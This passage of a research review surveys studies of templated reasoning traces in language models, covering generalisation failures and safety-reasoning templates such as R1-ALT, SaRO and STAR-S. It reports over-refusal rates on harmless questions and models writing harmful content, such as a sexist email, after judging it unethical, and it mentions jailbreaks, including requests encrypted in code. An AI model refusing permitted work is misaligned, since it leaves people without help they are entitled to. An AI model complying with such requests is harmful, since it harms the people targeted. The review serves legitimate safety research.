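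They then asked the original model about a different quantity in the same problem. On problems with 20 operations, the share of traces with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. Nearly all the extra steps belonged to the calculation for the original question. Any model trained on a template can produce traces that look well planned because the traces in its training data were well planned.

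### Whether the trace is reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from this research that nobody should read the text a model writes before its answer as reasoning or thought. The text resembles human working because models imitate human writing, and training usually rewards only the answer. In their view, convincing steps are not reliable evidence that the answer is right.

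They also see a practical danger. In a related experiment by members of the group, people who couldn't check answers themselves accepted more wrong ones when they saw a trace or its summary. The readers who found the CoTemp QA traces clear may have been prone to the same error.

Their claim is narrower than the paper's title, which is a call to stop treating these tokens as thinking traces. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy and that some may have a meaning people can interpret, but they object to assuming such a meaning without evidence. They also exempt tool calls, such as a database request, because another program has to act on those.

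As an alternative, they propose treating the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *PA* that makes a right answer more likely:

$$\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T+PA),T))>\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T),T))$$

The expression Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves *T*. On this account, the model learns during training to write useful additions, whether or not a person can understand them. The results with swapped maze traces fit this account well, but it would also fit if only correct traces had helped, because a correct calculation is a useful addition too. The account describes what traces do but doesn't predict which ones will work, and Kambhampati and colleagues themselves call it speculative.

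The most obvious objection is that much of the evidence comes from very small models. The maze and word-problem models had no general training, and the two small CoTemp QA students had under 2 billion parameters. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* grants that its results don't extend directly to frontier systems, but argues that failures in a simple, clean setting are harder to dismiss. That is a reasonable defence of the finding that right answers can follow invalid traces. It is a weaker defence of the claim that trace content hardly matters, because the two larger models, Qwen3-8B-Base on mazes and Llama-3.1-8B on CoTemp QA, both did better with right traces than with wrong or swapped ones in most comparisons.

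Another objection is that an invalid trace can still contain useful computation. The jumbled word problems are a clear example, and the long maze traces probably contain many more. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* makes this point itself and calls its conclusion "deliberately narrower" than saying that chain of thought doesn't matter. None of these studies measured whether the models trained on correct traces used their steps. That would take a different kind of test, such as changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

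A third possibility is that the extra tokens help regardless of their content. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens allow more computation before the answer. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) describes earlier studies in which models trained with filler, such as rows of dots, instead of meaningful tokens could still solve their problems. The benefit seems to be limited to certain tasks. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites one of these studies as finding that filler worked on a problem with parts that a model can handle in parallel, but didn't replace ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

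Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether extra tokens help by themselves, using 25 existing models. They had each model answer the same mathematical questions many times, then paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. For 13 reasoning models from various developers, the longer responses were 0.5 points less accurate on competition problems. They were 1.9 points more accurate for a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and longer responses were also more accurate on easier problems for some models without reasoning training. Where length did help, the extra text tended to contain checks of the result. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference.

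In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote traces in short and long forms and masked every number, so that the model had to redo the calculations. The longer forms helped, but meaningless filler of the same length did not. Extra computation is therefore probably not a general explanation for ordinary models. It could still explain the maze models' results, because those models trained on irrelevant traces from the start and could have learned to use the tokens for something else.

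Kambhampati and colleagues recommend basing trust on an independent check of the answer. That works for a maze, where a program can follow the path. It works less well for matching numbers in annual reports, where the only way to check an answer of "equivalent" may be to go through the steps again. In such tasks a developer can at least check the template slots. The word-problem results suggest that this is worthwhile, since answers after valid traces were right about three times as often as the rest.

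The check has to compare the trace with the source, because on the longest problems about half of the invalid traces that accompanied right answers looked fine when read alone. It also has to work without the answer key. The maze checker needs only the maze and the model's response, but the CoTemp QA checker compares the slots with the known relation and fact, which aren't available for a new question.

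## Cases the template does not fit

Checking a trace's slots against the source can catch a wrong date, but not a template that doesn't fit the case. For example, a trace for a bank transaction could give the account holder, the payment's direction and the memo correctly, then pick one of the 62 purposes when none of them fits.

A case may not fit a template because it is of a new type, needs a longer chain of steps, comes in a different format, or would lead an expert to drop the procedure altogether.

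Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give examples of new types and new lengths. They trained models on puzzles that each give a string of letters and two operations to apply to it. A rotation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Every trace gives the string after the first operation, the name of the second operation, and the answer, in that order.

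One model was trained only on examples of a rotation followed by a shift. When asked to rotate HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, but then followed the procedure from its training, naming a shift as the next operation and answering HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because two rotations of 13 places cancel out.

The models also kept to the lengths they were trained on. A model trained on four-letter strings turned the five letters IGLLQ into TYYV instead of TYYDV. Another, trained only on pairs of rotations, added extra letters to its trace when the question asked for a single rotation. A model trained on a four-step template will probably write four steps for a case that needs six.

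*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best example of a changed format. Its models learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt renamed the commands, for example "1 = up", the success rate fell to zero. In another test, the prompt gave the new names but the program accepted only the old ones. A Llama model still solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 92% under the original prompt, which shows that it could still play but kept using the old commands.

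The last kind of misfit, where the model should abandon the template partway through, is harder to test. Suppose BHP reissued its annual report because the share table was wrong. An analyst would stop comparing the old figures and find the corrected table. A model trained on the four-step template would probably locate, interpret, align and decide as usual, because none of its training traces stopped early.

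### More templated problems, lower scores

In *Can Structured Templates Facilitate LLMs in Tackling Harder Tasks?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) hoped that templated data would teach models how to solve problems. They extracted the general steps from the worked solution to a complex problem. For a problem about averages, the steps might be to sum the numbers, divide by the count and verify the result. A language model then wrote thousands of new problems that follow the same steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell as the number of generated problems grew from none to 100,000.

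To find out why, Yang, Fan and colleagues generated new problems from 1,000 originals in a mathematics collection. GPT-4 judged most of them much easier than the originals. The researchers conclude that large amounts of easy data teach a model to imitate patterns, while a smaller amount of hard data teaches it to reason.

That may be right, but the experiment doesn't separate difficulty from templating. The generated problems were templated, but they were also easier and more repetitive. Showing that the template was at fault would require a comparison with hard templated problems or easy untemplated ones. The model had also already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and training on almost any large set of easy text might have weakened what it learned from them.

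The evidence for training on harder problems is also weak. They report a score of 30.48% using a fifth as many problems from Open-R1, a harder collection. But their complete method, which includes reinforcement learning, has the same score to the second decimal. Fine-tuning on Open-R1 with their own annotations gave 27.7%, slightly below the model's original 28.3%.

Their remedy has three stages. In the first, a larger model summarises the procedure behind each solution in a few short steps, and the summary goes at the end of the training example. The summary tokens get extra weight in the loss:

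$$L=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i\notin S}\ell_i+w(t)\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i\Big),\qquad w(t)=w_0-(w_0-1)\frac{t}{T}$$

Here *S* is the set of summary tokens, ℓᵢ is the loss on token *i*, *N* is the number of tokens, and *t* is the current training step out of *T*. If the starting weight *w*₀ were 3, a summary token would count three times as much as a non-summary token at the start of training, twice as much halfway through, and the same at the end.

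In the second stage, a separate small model writes a plan for each problem, and the plan goes into the solver's prompt. For example, the plan for finding the longest side of a right triangle is to square each leg, sum the squares and take the square root. The solver's weights don't change.

The third stage combines the two. Yang, Fan and colleagues collected about 20,000 problems on which the solver did worst and had DeepSeek-R1 write traces that open with a plan, follow it and include a chance to revise it. They fine-tuned the solver on the 3,843 traces that followed the plan closely and reached the right answer, then applied reinforcement learning to all 20,000 problems. The table gives the mean percentage of right answers over eight runs, with the spread.

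| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 28.3 ± 5.9 | 22.7 ± 5.3 |
| Weighted summaries | 80.2 ± 0.6 | 84.8 ± 1.0 | 27.7 ± 6.0 | 23.8 ± 3.9 |
| Plan in the prompt | 73.8 ± 0.5 | 82.6 ± 1.1 | 32.7 ± 3.9 | 27.3 ± 5.3 |
| Complete method | 84.8 ± 0.7 | 84.2 ± 0.9 | 30.5 ± 2.6 | 25.0 ± 5.5 |

The complete method clearly helped on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its gain on AIME 2024, from 28.3 to 30.5, is well within the spread and equals less than one extra problem out of 30.

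Reinforcement learning seems to have produced much of the improvement. Before it, the third-stage model scored 79.8% on MATH-500, below the starting model. Yang, Fan and colleagues didn't run the same reinforcement learning without plans, so it is unknown how much the plans contributed to the final result. In the first stage, compared with fine-tuning on the same solutions without summaries, adding weighted summaries lowered the GSM8K score from 81.9% to 80.9% but raised the score on a test of physics, chemistry and mathematics from 52.0% to 53.7%.

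On GSM8K, putting a plan in the prompt lowered the solver's accuracy by about five points, to 73.8%, and cut its output from 1,250 tokens per problem to 470. This is the closest example in these results of a procedure that the solver should have dropped. Yang, Fan and colleagues suggest that it followed the plan "blindly". On the AIME problems, the solver wrote about as much with a plan as without one and did slightly better. The plan-writer had been trained on competition problems, and plans from an untrained version lowered GSM8K accuracy less, to 76.4%, so competition-style plans may have been a poor fit for easy problems.

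### Whether the reasoning is a mirage

Zhao and colleagues claim more broadly that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that fails as soon as test cases differ from training cases. They trained small models from scratch on the letter puzzles and also fine-tuned two ordinary language models. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the fine-tuned models got both the trace and the answer exactly right.

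| Test | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.5 | 0.01 |
| One operation, after training on two | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations, after training on two | 0 | 0.3 |
| Question with 5% noise | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Question with 30% noise | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The models fail in nearly all of these cases, even though each operation had appeared many times in their training data. In one test, the small models had trained on a rotation followed by a shift and were given the reverse order. They kept writing the old order, so every trace was wrong, but every answer was correct because both orders give the same result. When Zhao and colleagues introduced a third operation for which the order matters, the answers were wrong too.

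They support the claim with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on test cases satisfies

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat{R}_{\text{train}}+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *B* is the largest possible loss, *n* is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the test cases differ from the training cases, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. A combination that never occurs in training has no overlap, so Δ is 1 and the theorem allows a loss of at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible. The theorem therefore says nothing about exactly the cases in dispute. It also gives only an upper limit, and so can't show that a model must fail.

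The experiments are also open to good objections. Some of the "format" noise, such as deleting one of two operations, changes the question, and noise in the letters and operations did more damage than noise elsewhere. Training only on four-letter strings also gives a model no evidence that length can vary. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on varied lengths, it handled new lengths better.

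The failures were also easy to repair. A model quickly learned an unseen combination when only about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples contained it. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch because it widens the range of familiar cases without teaching a general method.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that count against a general version of the mirage claim, though they weren't replying to it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long free-form traces from the number game Countdown. The model's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The benefit depended on the model. The AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its size, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

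Ren and colleagues also found that performance on unfamiliar tasks often dipped early in fine-tuning and recovered later, so a short training run can make fine-tuning look worse than it is. This probably doesn't explain the letter puzzle results, because Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned for 24,000 steps and their models had mastered the training cases.

The traces themselves are a more likely explanation. A Countdown trace records trying one combination, checking it and trying another, a habit that is useful in other problems. A letter-puzzle trace follows a fixed sequence of steps, with no decisions. Most templated traces are more like letter-puzzle traces, so the mirage results are probably a better warning for template writers than for people who train on free-form traces.

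### Memorising or generalising

Some researchers blame fine-tuning itself. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks. In a card game, the model combined four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king were each worth 10 during training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and was tested on saying "left" or "right" instead. The table gives the success rate under the changed rules, counted per step for navigation.

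| Task | Start | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The collapse in navigation is large, while reinforcement learning gains only three or four points on cards. Chu and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned model, and found that it needed the fine-tuning stage to keep the model's output in a stable format.

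Lin and colleagues repeated the card experiment, added Sokoban, and got the same collapse. They attribute it to the unvarying training prompts. If every prompt says that a king is worth 10, the model can fit the training data without using that line. So they varied the prompts. In Sokoban, they replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and explained the words in the prompt. In the card game, they used several values for the face cards.

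They also added reasoning traces to the training data. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. "Renamed" means that arbitrary symbols replace the Sokoban commands, and "revalued" means that face cards are worth 5. The harder Sokoban puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Renamed | Harder | Cards, as trained | Revalued | Larger numbers | Five cards |
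|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 92 | 0 | 8 | 71 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 85 | 12 | 82 | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| Traces | 99 | 21 | 24 | 96 | 91 | 80 | 18 |
| Traces, varied prompts | 99 | 99 | 30 | 97 | 93 | 82 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43 | 10 | 2 | 92 | 87 | 65 | 37 |

Training on varied prompts fixed the failures on changed formats but barely improved results on harder cases. Adding reasoning traces did improve those results, and the combination beat reinforcement learning on every test except the one with five cards. With traces alone, the Sokoban model still handled new command names poorly.

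This refutes the idea that fine-tuning can only memorise, at least on these two tasks. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned models were trained to copy traces from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task. The comparison is also uneven in Sokoban, where Llama reached only 43% on its training puzzles with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its average over these same tests.

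The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning usually gets several attempts at each question, while fine-tuning gets one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question did better than fine-tuning on one correct solution per question. Fine-tuning on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, closed the gap. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of its data came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

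Again, most of the data came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Answer formatting may also account for some of the measured gap. One fine-tuned model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. That is far below chance, so the grader probably couldn't parse many of its answers.

Other results still favour reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that it consistently beat fine-tuning at structured reasoning for legal translation. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) offers an explanation based on the models' internal features. Fine-tuning quickly adds highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning mostly preserves those of the base model. This could explain why fine-tuning on narrow data does so much harm, and it is consistent with the finding that broader data does less.

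### How well the remedies work

Varying the wording has the clearest support and takes little effort. It raised Llama's score on renamed Sokoban commands from 0% to 85% without any traces. For number matching, a developer could vary the instruction, the answer words and the definition of a match, as long as the prompt explains each one and the answer changes with it. Rewording the template's fixed sentences is a separate change, and none of these experiments isolates its effect.

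Adding cases of the missing kind also seems to work well, since a handful was enough in the letter puzzles, but it can be hard to know what is missing. Longer cases are the easiest to anticipate. Models also failed on puzzles shorter than those in training and, in other work, on longer mazes, so the training set should cover a range of lengths. The evidence for adding harder problems in general is weaker, because Yang, Fan and colleagues never varied difficulty by itself.

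Several results support using reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. The plan-following model did poorly on MATH-500 until it was trained this way, and in Pang and colleagues' experiments reinforcement learning accounted for most of the performance on unfamiliar documents. However, it can stall when the model rarely succeeds, as may have happened with Llama in Sokoban.

Another option is to choose a template for each problem. *TemplateRL* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) builds its templates from five general actions: divide the problem, analyse its structure, take one step, reason through several steps, and check the work. A search tries many sequences of these actions on 500 problems and keeps the best sequence for each, which yields 103 different templates. The method stores each template with the average number of conditions in the problems it solved.

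For a new problem, the model counts the conditions and retrieves the templates whose averages are closest to that number. For example, a problem asking for the distance between two points in space has two conditions, so the method retrieves templates with averages of 1.8 and 2.1 rather than one with 3.5. One of the retrieved templates has the model divide the problem and take one step, and the other adds a check at the end. During reinforcement learning, the model makes its 16 attempts at each question using two such templates.

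This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score from 16.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 33.3%, which is five more problems out of 30. Scores also rose in subjects outside the training data, including graduate-level science (from 31.3% to 37.9%).

Choosing between strategies explains only part of the method's gain. On three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 49.3% and the full method averaged 64.7%. A version whose only action was to reason through several steps averaged 55.9%, so a single action was enough for about 40% of the gain.

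These templates also differ from an expert's procedure. "Divide, solve, check" contains no rule about court payments or financial years. Wu, Liao and colleagues leave expert-written templates to future work. In their tests, choosing a template by counting conditions worked better than matching problems by meaning (64.7% against 60.0%), but counting would work poorly in medicine, since a rash and a chest pain can come with the same number of findings. A system that uses expert templates would need to recognise the type of case, as the classifier in Hsu and colleagues' medical method does.

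The evidence for writing several templates for one task is mostly indirect. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in their training solutions and found 138, many of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used the rare methods more often to solve problems in other subjects. This suggests including a second or third valid procedure, though that may help only when the cases call for different methods. In number matching, where one procedure works for nearly every pair, extra templates might do little except make the traces inconsistent.

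The evidence is thinnest for cases where an expert would drop the procedure. Yang, Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write traces that include a chance to revise the plan, but they don't report what this step contributed. A developer could write training cases in which the right trace stops at the second step and gives the reason, such as a notice that the share table has been withdrawn. These cases would need to be common enough for the model to learn to stop early, and varied enough that it doesn't just learn to stop at the word "withdrawn".

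## Templates for reasoning about safety rules

Refusing a harmful request is a common case where a model should drop its usual procedure partway through, but reasoning models often continue. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) told a small reasoning model, s1-3B, to consider first whether a request was harmful, then asked it for a sexist email about a colleague. The model wrote that such an email would be unethical and illegal, but then wrote one anyway because the user had asked for it.

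Seven reasoning models detected harmful requests almost perfectly when In and colleagues asked them to, yet complied with most such requests, so recognising harm doesn't seem to be the difficulty. The researchers blame the usual layout of reasoning traces, in which the model restates the problem and then solves it without first deciding whether to solve it. *SafeChain* (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model became less safe after fine-tuning on long traces.

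A safety template adds a decision step that the reasoning would otherwise lack. The model identifies the request, compares it with a rule and decides how to respond. The comparison can take as much judgement as writing a differential diagnosis, even though the task seems to follow a fixed pattern.

### Deliberative alignment

The best-known early version of this training had no template. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which are now far out of date. Earlier safety training had used written policies only to label good and bad answers, so a model had to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI taught the rules directly:

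1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy text in the prompt, have the model reason about a request and answer it, and filter the results with a second model that can read the policy.
3. Delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune on the rest, so that the model has to recall the rules itself.
4. Apply reinforcement learning, with the second model supplying the reward.

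The model writes these traces in its own words, but they refer to a written policy. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. Without a template, the model decodes the message, names it as a request for help with wrongdoing, compares it with the policy it recalls, which forbids such help, and decides to refuse.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 was also much better at reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy traces.

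### R1-ALT's three parts

In and colleagues fixed the layout instead. They call their training method AltTrain and the resulting models R1-ALT. For the sexist email, a training trace might read:

- **Problem understanding:** "Okay, the user wants a sexist email about a colleague."
- **Harmfulness assessment:** "I think this instruction is harmful because it demeans someone for her sex."
- **Conditional reasoning:** "Therefore, no further consideration is necessary for this instruction."

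The first part is the opening sentence of DeepSeek-R1's trace for the request. GPT-4o writes the second part. The third is a fixed sentence if the request is harmful, and the rest of DeepSeek-R1's trace if it isn't. The training set has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, drawn at random from SafeChain's data. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one GPU.

The table gives results for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, averaged over six tests, four of which use jailbreaks. "Over-refusal" is the percentage of harmless requests it refused on XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python program. "Reasoning" is the average score on three mathematics tests and one coding test. Each training set has about 1,000 examples.

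| Training | Harmful, 7B | Over-refusal, 7B | Reasoning, 7B | Harmful, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B | Reasoning, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 58.1 |
| SafeChain | 71.3 | 0.4 | 67.1 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| STAR-1 | 21.3 | 30.0 | 71.2 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 56.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 6.8 | 29.2 | 55.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 54.1 |
| R1-ALT | 14.3 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 59.8 |

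SafeChain consists of DeepSeek-R1's ordinary traces, filtered for safety. STAR-1 consists of shorter traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with safety instructions in its prompt. R1-ALT is much safer than SafeChain and keeps most of the reasoning ability. About half of the 7B model's loss in reasoning comes from answering two fewer of the 30 AIME 2024 problems correctly. The model also refuses almost a third of the harmless questions.

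DirectRefusal replaces the whole trace with a short statement such as "I should not answer this question". The statement contains no assessment, yet on the 7B model DirectRefusal prevented more harm than R1-ALT. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore not evidence that a model has assessed anything. DirectRefusal lowered the 7B model's coding score from 77.4% to 31.1%, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) also describes short templated refusals as effective but potentially damaging to reasoning ability. The damage seems to shrink with model size, since a 32-billion-parameter model lost only 0.3 points on average.

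### Removing and rewording the parts

In and colleagues then removed each part of the template in turn.

| Template | Harmful, 7B | Over-refusal, 7B | Reasoning, 7B | Harmful, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B | Reasoning, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14.3 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 59.8 |
| No problem understanding | 1.7 | 20.4 | 70.5 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 56.3 |
| No harmfulness assessment | 31.5 | 18.8 | 71.5 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 59.4 |
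| No conditional reasoning | 8.5 | 45.2 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 59.3 |
| Conditional sentence reworded | 12.5 | 20.4 | 68.3 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 59.9 |

Their conclusion that every part is essential is too strong. Removing the problem understanding improved the 7B model on all three measures and hurt only the 8B model's reasoning. Removing the conditional part clearly hurt the 7B model's reasoning but hardly affected the 8B model's.

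Removing the assessment had the clearest effect, doubling or tripling the number of harmful answers. Without it, the models still kept 75% and 86% of the full template's improvement over no training. When a trace restates the request and then goes straight to "no further consideration is necessary", the model still has to decide, but it writes no reason for its decision.

For the last row, the fixed sentence was changed to "Hence, this instruction requires no additional consideration." In and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the models follow the structure and don't depend on one phrase. But they tested only one rewording, and it had the same meaning. The harm and reasoning scores barely changed, but the 7B model's over-refusal fell by 11 points, which is 28 of the 250 questions. If rewording one sentence can produce a change that large by chance, some of the other differences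 in the table could also be chance.

The number of harmless examples in the training set mattered far more than the wording.

| Harmless examples | Harmful, 7B | Over-refusal, 7B | Harmful, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 84.4 | 1.6 | 84.8 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 78.0 | 2.1 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 51.6 | 3.7 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 14.3 | 31.6 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 73.4 | 2.0 | 73.8 | 0.8 |

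With 500 harmless examples, the template gave almost no protection, even though every trace still contained an assessment. It did no better than SafeChain, so R1-ALT's lead over SafeChain may come as much from the mix of requests as from the structure.

Length could explain why the change is so abrupt. Training examples average 167 tokens, and the trained model writes about 69 tokens per request. If harmful examples are also about 69 tokens long, the 100 harmless ones must average roughly 1,000 tokens and make up more than half of the training text. With 500 harmless examples, they would make up around 90% of the text, and most of the loss would come from ordinary problem solving.

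Adding more data of both kinds worked better than changing the mix. With 3,000 examples, over-refusal fell to 2.4% for both models, while harmful answers stayed at 10.4% and 4.7%. This is the study's best evidence that the models learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a change in their general tendency to refuse would have lowered one error rate and raised the other.

### Reasoning compared with answers alone

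Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SaRO*, tested what the reasoning adds to ordinary safety training on requests and answers, which R1-ALT's tests don't show. Following their template, GPT-4o rephrases the request, checks it against safety policies, and then reflects on the reasoning and corrects it. They fine-tuned base models on about 2,500 safety examples and 8,000 general ones, with and without the reasoning.

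A second training stage taught the models to prefer traces in which the safety reflection comes earlier. The table gives the percentages of attacks that succeeded on two jailbreak tests, harmless requests that were refused, and competition mathematics problems that were solved.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | PAIR | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Answers only | 39.8 | 76.8 | 14.6 | 12.8 |
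| Llama-3-8B | With reasoning | 23.4 | 35.2 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Both stages | 13.8 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | Answers only | 32.2 | 58.8 | 9.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | With reasoning | 27.2 | 43.9 | 3.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | Both stages | 13.3 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 51.8 |

Training on reasoning traces reduced both successful attacks and over-refusal, which simply refusing more often couldn't do. Putting the same steps in a prompt, without training, instead raised the success rate of PAIR attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 47.7% to 61.5%. The trained models write much longer answers, with Llama's averaging 431 tokens instead of 154 after the first stage. Training on the shortest of five sampled traces cut this average to 255 but made the model slightly less safe.

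In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, a study from Amazon, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) had several copies of one model write each trace together. One copy identifies the user's possible intentions, both harmless and malicious, and drafts reasoning under five written policies. Two copies then take turns correcting and extending the draft until they agree or reach the round limit. A final copy removes repetition, deceptive reasoning and anything that conflicts with the policies.

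Training on 5,000 of these safety traces, plus 5,000 general ones, raised a Mistral 7B model's share of safe responses to real unsafe prompts from 31.0% to 86.0%. Training on existing safe answers without reasoning raised it only to 33.5%, but those answers came from an older public dataset, so the two sets differed in answer quality as well as in reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, which was already safe, training on the traces lowered its score on five academic subjects from 75.8% to 60.5% and raised the share of harmless questions it refused from 0.8% to 6.4%.

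When a single copy of the model wrote the traces from the same policies, the students were about as safe but refused noticeably more harmless requests. Kumarage and colleagues think these students overfitted to shallow, incomplete reasoning about the policies. An automatic grader gave the single-copy traces a lower score for following the policies (3.85 out of 5, versus 4.27) but rated them almost equal in relevance, coherence and completeness. The single copy also skipped the separate analysis of intentions and the final clean-up, so the discussion may not explain the difference.

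### The case against fixed steps

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares templated safety traces with short and long free-form ones. It describes the template as consistent and easy to link to a policy, but rigid when a request is unusual or subtly phrased. Short traces worked about as well as long ones.

In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence made of fixed steps can fail if the model misses the harm at one of them. They let the model develop its own reasoning about a set of rules. They give it the rules, a request, and sometimes the start of a bad trace that it has to correct. If it still gives a harmful answer, they add a hint that the request is harmful and the opening may be flawed. They keep only the traces that refuse harmful requests or answer harmless ones, train the original model on them, and repeat the cycle.

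After two rounds of STAR-S training, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses to 93.6% of jailbreak prompts, averaged over six tests. Fine-tuning the model once on its own rule-guided traces gave 81.1%. RealSafe-R1, whose training traces refuse explicitly as soon as they identify harm, reached 84.2%. But it responded safely to only 35.2% of requests encrypted inside computer code, compared with 89.9% for STAR-S. This fits the objection to fixed steps, since a model can't assess a request it hasn't decoded. However, RealSafe-R1's traces don't follow a strict template, and Wu and colleagues didn't test one.

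Self-teaching may not be necessary either. Traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with the same rules in its prompt, gave 92.9%. Adding general rules about being helpful lowered over-refusal from 15.9% to 11.6% with almost no change in safety. A safety template could likewise include a slot for the legitimate reasons someone might have for asking.

The hints make some of these traces answer-aware. Such traces hurt results in mathematics, but here removing the hints made the model less safe. This may be because a request's harmfulness is usually easy to see once someone points it out, whereas knowing a mathematical answer doesn't show how to derive it.

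### Fixed fields for a compliance judge

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, a study from the bank Capital One, use a template for a different job. Their model doesn't answer users. It reads a user's message and a list of policies, and decides whether the message violates each one. Its output has fixed fields:

- what the message asks for
- what the policy covers, considered separately from the message
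- how the policy applies to the message
- the verdict, "violation" or "compliance"

The policies come with each request and may not have appeared in the model's training. This approach resembles the number-matching template, because the model interprets two texts separately before comparing them. In an automatic mode, the model also labels each policy as easy or hard and fills in the reasoning fields only for the hard ones.

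A small Gemma model had an F1 score of 86.6 on unfamiliar policies without reasoning and 88.2 with reasoning on every policy. The automatic mode also reached 88.2 but generated about a third fewer tokens. Reasoning made little difference on easy policies, but on hard ones it raised the F1 of a weaker 4-billion-parameter model from 21.8 to 44.9.

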